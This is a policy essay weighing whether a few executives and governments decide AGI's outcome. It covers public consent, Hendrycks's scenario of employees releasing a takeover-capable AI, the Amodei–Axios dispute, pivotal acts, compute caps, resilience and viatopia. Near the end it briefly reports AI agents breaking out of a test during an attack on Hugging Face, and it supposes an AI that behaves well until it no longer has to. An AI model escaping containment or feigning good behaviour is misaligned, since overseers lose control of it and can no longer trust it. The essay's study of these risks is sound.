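Saying that a few people decide the outcome of AGI also doesn't mean endorsing their power. Still, people who hear often enough that five executives control the future may stop trying to influence it themselves, which O'Sullivan calls learned helplessness. That doesn't seem to have happened to the Americans who voted against data centers in November 2026.

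### Who agreed to this?

Émile Torres, a longtime critic of longtermism, thinks that if the executives are right about the stakes, their position is worse. In Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, published in September 2026, Torres imagines a fertilizer company in Toronto announcing that its new compound might explode and kill everyone in North America. The authorities would rush to arrest the people responsible. AI executives have claimed even greater dangers from their own products and kept working on them. Torres calls this "a form of tyranny", because nobody asked the people whose lives are at risk.

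Torres overstates one of the claims. Amodei's 25% was his estimate of the chance that things go really badly, which includes outcomes other than everyone dying. But the argument would hardly change if the figure were 5%.

In 2016 Altman told *The New Yorker* that if he weren't involved in OpenAI, he would wonder why it got to decide what happened to him. He said OpenAI was therefore planning a way for much of the world to elect representatives to a new governing board, but no such election has taken place.

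The journalist Garrison Lovely (2026) makes a related complaint in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, arguing that AI companies ask people how they would adjust the technology but never whether it should exist. Anthropic, for example, helped consult about 1,000 Americans on Claude's constitution, the document that sets out how the model should behave. Companies are free to ignore the answers. Lovely thinks a legitimate democratic process would have started with the decision whether to build the technology.

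Timing makes public oversight harder. In a television interview in September, Amodei said he would accept oversight or "joint governance" by a combination of elected governments, but that arranging it would take years. He has also written that powerful AI could arrive as early as 2027. If he is right about both, leaders will make the key decision before the public has a say.

The companies' defenders can reply that new technologies don't normally need a vote. Legislatures can restrict them, and Americans elected a president and a Congress that have mostly chosen not to. Trump dismissed a slowdown even after several company heads had asked for one. But about 96% of the world's people live outside the United States, and they would die too if AGI caused human extinction.

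An executive might also say that a less careful rival would take the same risk anyway. That may explain the decision, and might even make it wise, but it doesn't mean anyone else has given permission.

It is harder to say what would count as permission. If everyone had to agree, any one of eight billion people could veto the technology, even for someone dying of a disease it might cure. A majority vote is more practical, and Torres expects it would end the project. The polls in the article don't quite show this, because people can worry about a technology without wanting to shut down research on it. In one poll, 53% of American employees had a negative view of AI and 43% had a positive one. In another, half of American adults were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, and 10% were more excited than concerned. The case for more public control is stronger, since Castro (2026)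 notes in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that recent polling found broad support for greater oversight.

The consent argument is in tension with O'Sullivan's criticism. He thinks talk of superintelligence exaggerates the danger and so gives the companies too much authority. Torres and Lovely think that the more seriously anyone takes the danger, the less authority the companies should have. Their case for a referendum depends on AI being dangerous.

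### The morals of a few employees

If the companies do decide, the moral views of their staff could affect everyone. Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, argues in AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026) that those views are both unusual and dangerous. He thinks a large fraction of the people developing AI lean toward total utilitarianism, on which the right act is the one that produces the greatest sum of well-being, no matter who or what has it. He reasons roughly as follows:

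1. AI systems may turn out to be sentient.
2. They might get far more pleasure than people do from the same resources, and there could be far more of them.
3. A total utilitarian should then prefer to give the resources to them.
4. If human control stands in the way, a utilitarian might accept some risk of human extinction to remove it.

In his main example, the public votes to limit the power of AI and keep people in charge. Some employees believe AI would govern better and regard the vote as disastrous lock-in. They release a system that can take over.

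Total utilitarianism is a linear view of value, so a strict believer would accept almost certain extinction for a tiny chance of a universe full of blissful machines, a gamble like the one MacAskill and Moorhouse discuss.

Few people are that strict, and Hendrycks accepts that perhaps none of the employees he has in mind would endorse extinction. Many might prefer a compromise like the one he finds in a paper by the philosophers Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, in which machines with a great capacity for happiness get 99.99% of the resources and people get the rest. He worries that nobody can control the outcome precisely enough to guarantee people their 0.01%.

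Hendrycks has thin evidence about what employees believe. Part of it is one researcher's guess about the whole profession. Andrew Critch estimates that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because AI would be morally superior, and that another 5% or so accept it because AI would be fitter to survive. Hendrycks also lists marriages and a shared house that connect senior people at Anthropic to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, but personal ties are weak evidence of how someone would treat humanity. Hendrycks has himself advised xAI, a competitor of Anthropic's, though that doesn't make him wrong.

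Even if Critch's figure is right, the danger depends on how many people have to agree. Suppose ten people control a company's most dangerous system, and each independently has a 10% chance of being comfortable with extinction. There is a 65% chance that at least one of them is, but only about a 1 in 7,000 chance that a majority are. A rule that nobody can release a model alone would remove most of the risk. The rule would help less if colleagues think alike, and Hendrycks says that effective altruists at several companies have preferred to hire fellow utilitarians.

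Hendrycks would like AI to follow common-sense morality rather than utilitarianism. He suggests a theory called Eigenism, under which each person should care about others in proportion to how closely connected they are. This explains why parents may put their own children first. But people have also used closeness to justify favoring their own race or nation, and impartiality was one of the better arguments against doing so. Hendrycks also wants the government to block utilitarian influence inside AI companies once AI can do most of the research. A few officials would then decide which moral views were acceptable.

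All of this assumes that employees have a real choice. If competition forces every company to do much the same thing, employees' ethical beliefs hardly matter.

### Axios and Amodei

A similar question led to a public quarrel in November 2026, when Mills (2026), in *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*, reported for the news site Axios that a view common inside Anthropic was that humanity should hand some decisions to superintelligent AI. People familiar with the company's internal discussions told her that some employees thought people would, and in many cases should, safely give up authority instead of fighting to keep it. The reasoning starts from cases like self-driving cars, where insisting on a human driver looks irrational once there is statistical evidence that the machine kills fewer people. The same might one day be true of preventing disasters.

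Mills also cited Amodei's statement in February that people would want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases", and a 2024 essay in which Amodei described a possible economy where AI systems distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in people, perhaps using principles derived from human values. Mills also cited an old company slide, disclosed in litigation, that described a "utopia ruled by god in a box". But Mills noted that Amodei had also said there would be many cases where people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions, and that a spokesperson said Anthropic trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

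Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He said he had written hundreds of pages about the need for AI to answer to "legitimate democratic processes". In the long extracts published in *Anthropic CEO Denies Calling For World to 'Surrender Human Free Will'* (Nash, 2026), he compares government by AI to autocracy, whose defenders have claimed since ancient times that it makes faster and better decisions. He doubts this claim, and thinks people shouldn't give up self-determination for efficiency even if it is true.

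Amodei distinguished governing from doing a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, and had mixed views about automating tasks. Constantin (2026), in *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'*, adds that Amodei would accept limits on how autonomously AI is used to build its successors, and a slower rollout where people need time to adapt to losing their jobs. He also accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products", according to Mills's follow-up, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (2026). Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, agreed with his criticism of the slogans. Axios stood by its report.

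Both accounts could be mostly true. Mills described what some employees think about handing over *some* decisions, and Amodei denied that he wants to hand over government. The phrase about free will describes what critics fear this would lead to and isn't a quotation from anyone at Anthropic. But Mills's sources are unnamed, so outsiders can't tell how many employees hold the view, and rival companies have a reason to make the leader look frightening. Castro found that Altman's stated position, which rejects a gradual handover of society to AI, closely resembles Amodei's.

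The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026) noted that Amodei's reply did not address his earlier remarks. His distinction is clear for a car, but an AI that decided how much money everyone received would be governing by most people's standards. He had raised that only as a possibility, but he could have said whether he still considers it acceptable.

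The two sides also mean different things by democracy. If a democratic process means elected governments set rules for AI, Amodei can point to the audits and speed limits he has asked Congress to impose. But Lovely wants the public to decide first whether anyone should build it.

### When belief starts the race

Talk of a decisive moment can change what people do before anyone knows whether the moment is real. O'Sullivan describes how investors put money into AGI because it seems close, researchers follow the money, and other kinds of AI research struggle for funds. Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, also attributes the field's extraordinary investment and political attention to inflated promises.

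The belief can do damage even if it is false. In *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, Newport accuses OpenAI of negligence in how it pursued a good result on a hacking test that it saw as a milestone toward superintelligence. He acknowledges that the company may also have wanted to impress investors.

Talk of a race can also lead governments to start one. In a stag hunt, each side will slow down if it trusts the other to do the same, so a widely read essay could set off a race by making each side doubt the other, even if the technology hadn't changed. If a government then merged its AI companies to win, the claim that the outcome depends on a few people would become truer.

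But believing that a technology will work doesn't guarantee that it will. In the 1980s, partly out of fear of Japan, the Reagan administration spent a billion dollars on a Strategic Computing Initiative with goals much like those of AGI projects. AI Now says the initiative failed even by its own standards. Belief in AI's power can also lead people to want to slow its development, as Amodei did when he feared what it might do.

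The best-known attempt to persuade Washington was *Situational Awareness*, which Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024, soon after OpenAI dismissed him. He thought it "strikingly plausible" that by 2027 AI could do the work of an AI researcher. Vast numbers of automated researchers might then make a decade of progress in a year or less, he argued, and a lead of even a few months could be decisive in a war. He wanted the United States and its allies to stay well ahead of China, partly to leave time for safety, and he wanted the labs to guard their secrets far more closely. He wrote that perhaps a few hundred people understood what was coming, most of them in San Francisco and the AI labs. He also wrote that "no startup can handle superintelligence", and he expected the U.S. government to be running its own AGI project by 2027 or 2028.

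In November 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. The following July, the White House called its AI plan *Winning the Race*. Aschenbrenner started an investment fund named after his essay, and by 2025 it managed more than $1.5 billion. Critics can reasonably point out that he profits when people agree with him, though he could answer that he was willing to bet on what he had written.

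It is hard to know how much the essay changed. The United States had already restricted exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022, and the companies were competing fiercely before he wrote it. His technical forecast looks much less eccentric now than it did to many readers in 2024, although AI still does poorly at making research discoveries alone. His political forecast has not come true so far. The government hasn't merged the labs, and Anthropic has sold shares to the public. American leaders have adopted his view that the country must win, but they have left AI development to the kind of companies he thought couldn't handle it.

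## What should people do if the thesis is true, and if it is false?

Someone with a year to spend on making AGI turn out well could try to persuade the heads of AI companies, help draft a law, or teach hospitals to defend themselves against hackers. The most useful option depends on which of the four claims are true.

If all four are true, influence over a few decision-makers matters more than almost anything else. An adviser who persuades one chief executive to delay a dangerous system might achieve more than a million voters. Leaders can also change their public positions quickly. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours in September 2026, though what they did afterwards was much more modest.

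If the few-people claim is false, people should work on law, institutions and public opinion, because legislatures, courts and voters will share in the decision. If the timing claim is false, there is time to learn from mistakes. Governments can wait for small accidents and write rules to prevent larger ones, as they did with aircraft, and donors may do better to invest their money and give it later. If the two-outcome claim is false, preventing a catastrophe is not enough, as Forethought's *Better Futures* (2025) argues, and some people should also work on who will own the stars and how to treat digital beings.

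The choice claim is different because every plan depends on it. If it is true of governments but false of company heads, people should change the incentives those companies face. If it is false of everyone, no plan affects the outcome, so that possibility gives no reason to prefer one plan to another.

### One act or many?

The plan that relies on the fewest people is the pivotal act, a single intervention that stops anyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that somebody will have to carry one out with the help of a powerful AI. His reasoning goes roughly as follows:

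1. People learn from their mistakes with weak AI systems. They can't learn from a mistake that kills everyone, so the first attempt to run a system that dangerous has to succeed.
2. One careful team isn't enough. Two years after the leading project is able to destroy the world, he expects five others to be able to do it too.
3. The careful team must therefore use its AI to stop the others while it is still ahead.
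4. No weak AI could do this. The team needs a system that could kill everyone but that it has successfully designed not to.

His usual example is "burn all GPUs", which means sending out microscopic machines to destroy the world's AI chips. He uses it as a slight overestimate of how much power a pivotal act would take, and doesn't recommend doing it.

Andrew Critch accepts that AGI could cause extinction, and that if the world lets other projects keep running, one of them probably will. But in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022) he argues that planning a pivotal act does harm long before anyone can carry it out. Rivals who hear that a lab intends to destroy their hardware will fear for their own safety and race to build AGI first. The lab also has to hire people who are willing to attack other companies, and they may be willing to turn on their employer too. If the lab does get the AI it wants,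 it will be under pressure to use it before somebody intervenes.

Critch also thinks the argument leaves out everyone outside the lab. A company will probably develop other startling abilities before it has AGI, and can show them to governments that hadn't believed they were possible. In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022), he proposes that many states and companies each make part of the change. His example of a pivotal process is an "AI immune system", in which the internet becomes much more secure and a network of devices uses electromagnetic pulses to disable any computer that seems to be running a rogue AI.

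Yudkowsky replied in the comments that this sounded less frightening only because it was vaguer. He asked who would monitor every computer in the world, and what would happen to countries that refused. Another commenter wondered whether the system would fire a missile into China or Russia if it suspected a computer there, perhaps wrongly. These are good objections to the immune system, but weaker ones to pivotal processes in general, because those could include a treaty with inspectors.

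The two men disagree most about whether outsiders will act on evidence. As a commenter on Critch's first post complained, "Humanity should do X" is not a plan. The events of 2026 gave each side some support. The evidence persuaded Amodei and many of his competitors' staff, including OpenAI's chief scientist, who signed the lab employees' July letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). But it didn't persuade Trump, whose help they needed.

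### Closing the gates

Aguirre wants governments to do the stopping. His plan measures computing in FLOP, or floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. Aguirre proposes these rules:

- Companies report any model that takes more than 10²⁵ operations to train or runs at more than 10¹⁸ operations a second.
- Nobody may put more than 10²⁷ operations into a model or run one at more than 10²⁰ operations a second.
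- Developers of systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence are liable for any harm, even if they were careful, and some executives could face criminal charges. A system without one of these qualities, such as a self-driving car, gets more lenient treatment.
- A regulator licenses models in tiers. For the most capable ones, developers must guarantee safety before they start building.

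The chips could help with enforcement. A chip can show roughly where it is by answering a coded signal. Nothing travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within a hundredth of a second is at most 1,500 kilometers from the sender. Manufacturers could also design chips to stop working when a license expires.

When Aguirre set the cap in March 2025, it was above any existing system, but the leading companies have been catching up with it. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known training run used about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, half the cap, and finds that the computing used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year. A rough estimate in the online discussion of *My picture of the present in AI* puts Anthropic's Mythos at about 10²⁷ operations. Governments could set a lower cap, but they might then have to withdraw models that people already use.

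A bigger problem is that a fixed cap gets weaker as algorithms improve. Aguirre admits this, and cites a study in which the computing needed for the same performance in image recognition fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. At that rate, a model trained at the cap five years from now would match one trained today with nearly 100 times as much computing. Governments would have to keep lowering the cap or restrict research as well, and research is much harder to monitor than chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests, for example, that an agreement might limit computer code to 5% of a model's training data. It also proposes testing whether models are good at AI research, but acknowledges that nobody can yet establish an upper limit on what a model can do.

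Yudkowsky's institute now proposes a halt of this stricter kind. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would have the United States and China lead a ban on training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a thousandth of Aguirre's cap. The agreement would also forbid research that leads toward superintelligence. Anyone with more than 16 top AI chips, about $500,000 worth in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. The agreement has to cover the whole world because, if only the United States paused, a Chinese company might catch up in just six months.

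Any authority that can inspect every data center and forbid research could abuse those powers. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this risk and the loss of useful AI, but think the current course carries a greater risk of authoritarianism. They also acknowledge that the political will doesn't exist yet. Political support had grown slightly by September 2026. Senator Sanders introduced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and create a Cabinet-level department for AI (Barrett (2026), *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). More than 70 British MPs and peers asked Andy Burnham's government to support a ban, but it answered that this was not the right approach (Stan (2026), *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*).

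### Restrict AI or prepare for it?

Narayanan and Kapoor would put the effort into resilience, which is society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. In their May 2026 reply to Derek Thompson, the Knight Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they argue that limiting who can have powerful AI gains a few months at most, because open models are only that far behind. A society that relies on the limit has no other defense if somebody finds a much cheaper way to train models.

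Aguirre compares AI chips to enriched uranium, which is scarce and very hard to make. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that AI has no such bottleneck, since the main techniques are well known and other countries can match the best models within months. Both could be right, because they mostly worry about different things. Chip controls do little to keep today's AI capabilities away from criminals, but they might delay a system nobody has built yet.

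The case for resilience draws on the history of computer security. In the 1990s, the US government restricted exports of encryption software for fear that criminals would use it. It later relaxed the restrictions, and encryption made online banking possible. For years, automated tools have been far better than people at finding certain software flaws. Anyone can download them, but they have mainly helped defenders, who know their own systems better than an attacker. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to help schools, hospitals and power grids use AI in the same way. They also want companies that make synthetic DNA to screen their orders, so that a terrorist with excellent advice from an AI still can't get the materials.

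Some of these measures are worth taking whatever AI turns out to be. In their earlier Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they list early-warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government. But they admit that other measures conflict. Open models spread power and help defenders if AI is a normal technology, but could release an uncontrollable superintelligence if it isn't. Restrictions might contain a superintelligence, but would also leave a few companies in charge and expose everyone to the same flaws.

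Yudkowsky's point about the first attempt is the hardest for advocates of resilience to answer, because humanity could not recover from extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor think that an AI with dangerous faults would fail at less important jobs first, so nobody would trust it with more important ones. OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra fits this account. The attack on Hugging Face fits it less well, since the agents broke out of a test before anyone had given them a real job. A sufficiently capable AI might also behave well until it no longer had to.

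Resilience also takes laws, money and cooperation between agencies, and Narayanan and Kapoor concede that the US government is bad at all three. Restriction can at least give society time to build resilience. When Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses in encryption, they kept their methods secret while organizations moved to safer standards.

### High ground

None of these plans covers what people should do after they have saved the world. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), MacAskill proposes aiming for a state of society that is on track for a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. He compares this to lost hikers climbing to higher ground to see which way to go. A viatopia would be rich and peaceful, with a very low risk of catastrophe. It would keep many futures possible, and its people could reconsider their values and let the better arguments prevail.

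MacAskill contrasts aiming for viatopia with designing a utopia, which past generations have done badly, and with solving the most urgent problems one by one. But a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of his essay, *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, asked for examples of where aiming for viatopia would lead to different actions than solving problems one by one. People who solve problems one by one also want wealth, knowledge and safety. MacAskill's own example is whether to speed up AI to cure diseases or slow it down to gain wisdom and security. Viatopia includes both abundance and safety, so aiming for it doesn't determine how much of one to give up for the other.

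The idea of viatopia is more useful for decisions that nobody can reverse. Two governments on the brink of war might settle their dispute by dividing up the solar system forever. Somebody solving one problem at a time might accept that, while a supporter of viatopia would want the treaty to expire. Yet MacAskill also wants viatopia's institutions to be hard to overturn. That is a mild form of lock-in, and whoever set up the institutions would have decided what counts as a better argument.

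### What each plan assumes

| Plan | Timing | Two-outcome | Choice | Few-people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pivotal act | Yes | Only the catastrophe | Yes | Yes, a single team |
| Pivotal process | Yes, but with time to cooperate | No | Yes | No |
| Closing the gates | Yes | Only the catastrophe | Yes | Partly, since a few governments and chip firms enforce it |
| Resilience | No | No | Yes | No |
| Viatopia | Yes | No | Yes | No |

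Resilience relies on the fewest assumptions, so it is the least likely to be a complete waste. A plan that relies on more assumptions may still be better, because it can be worth much more if they are true.

### A decision at 30%

Suppose a foundation can fund one of two projects. Persuading leaders would raise the chance of a good outcome by 1 percentage point if the bifurcation thesis is true and not at all if it is false. Strengthening institutions would raise it by 0.3 points either way. The expected benefit of persuasion is 1 point multiplied by the probability that the thesis is true, so persuasion is the better project only if that probability is above 30%.

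Suppose a foundation gives each of the four claims a 70% chance. If it treats them as independent, the chance that all four are true is 24%, and it should fund institutions. If it thinks an intelligence explosion would tend to make all four true together, it might put that chance at 36%, and it should fund persuasion.

The example treats the thesis as all or nothing, but a leader's decision could matter just as much if the alternatives were a good future and a mediocre one. The case for persuasion would then depend only on the claims about timing, choice and the small number of people involved. If these claims are independent and each has a 70% chance of being true, there is a 34% chance that all three are true, which is enough to reverse the foundation's first decision.

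The other numbers could also be different:

- **Institutions may be too slow.** The European Union's AI Act took about three and a half years to go from proposal to force. If the thesis is true and AGI is two years away, stronger institutions might add only 0.1 points. Persuasion is then better whenever p is above 25%.
- **Misplaced confidence can do harm.** If the thesis is false, telling leaders that they hold humanity's fate in their hands might start a race or help them gain power they shouldn't have. If that costs 0.2 points, persuasion is better only when p is above 42%.
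- **Most people can't reach the leaders.** The full point assumes an adviser whom Altman or Xi would listen to. A nurse in Ohio has a vote and a representative in Congress, so strengthening institutions is probably her better option even if she is sure the thesis is true.

Narayanan and Kapoor reject calculations like these. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash from past crashes, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the deck, but nobody has either kind of evidence about AI risk. Narayanan and Kapoor would choose policies that still help, or at least do no harm, if their assumptions are wrong. *Radical Optionality*, a proposal from the Institute for Law & AI, also responds to deep uncertainty. It calls for governments to build up their ability to deal with AI now, before anyone knows which powers they will need. But a foundation with one grant to give still has to choose,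 and if it accepts the other figures and pays for persuasion, it is betting that the thesis is more than 30% likely.

The money may not all have to go to one project. Suppose each project's benefit grows with the square root of the money spent on it, so half the money achieves about 71% of the result. At p = 30%, either project alone is worth 0.3 points, but splitting the money between them is worth about 0.42. The projects can also help each other. A chief executive who wants to slow down needs a law that binds rivals, and legislators are more likely to pass one if the companies ask for it.
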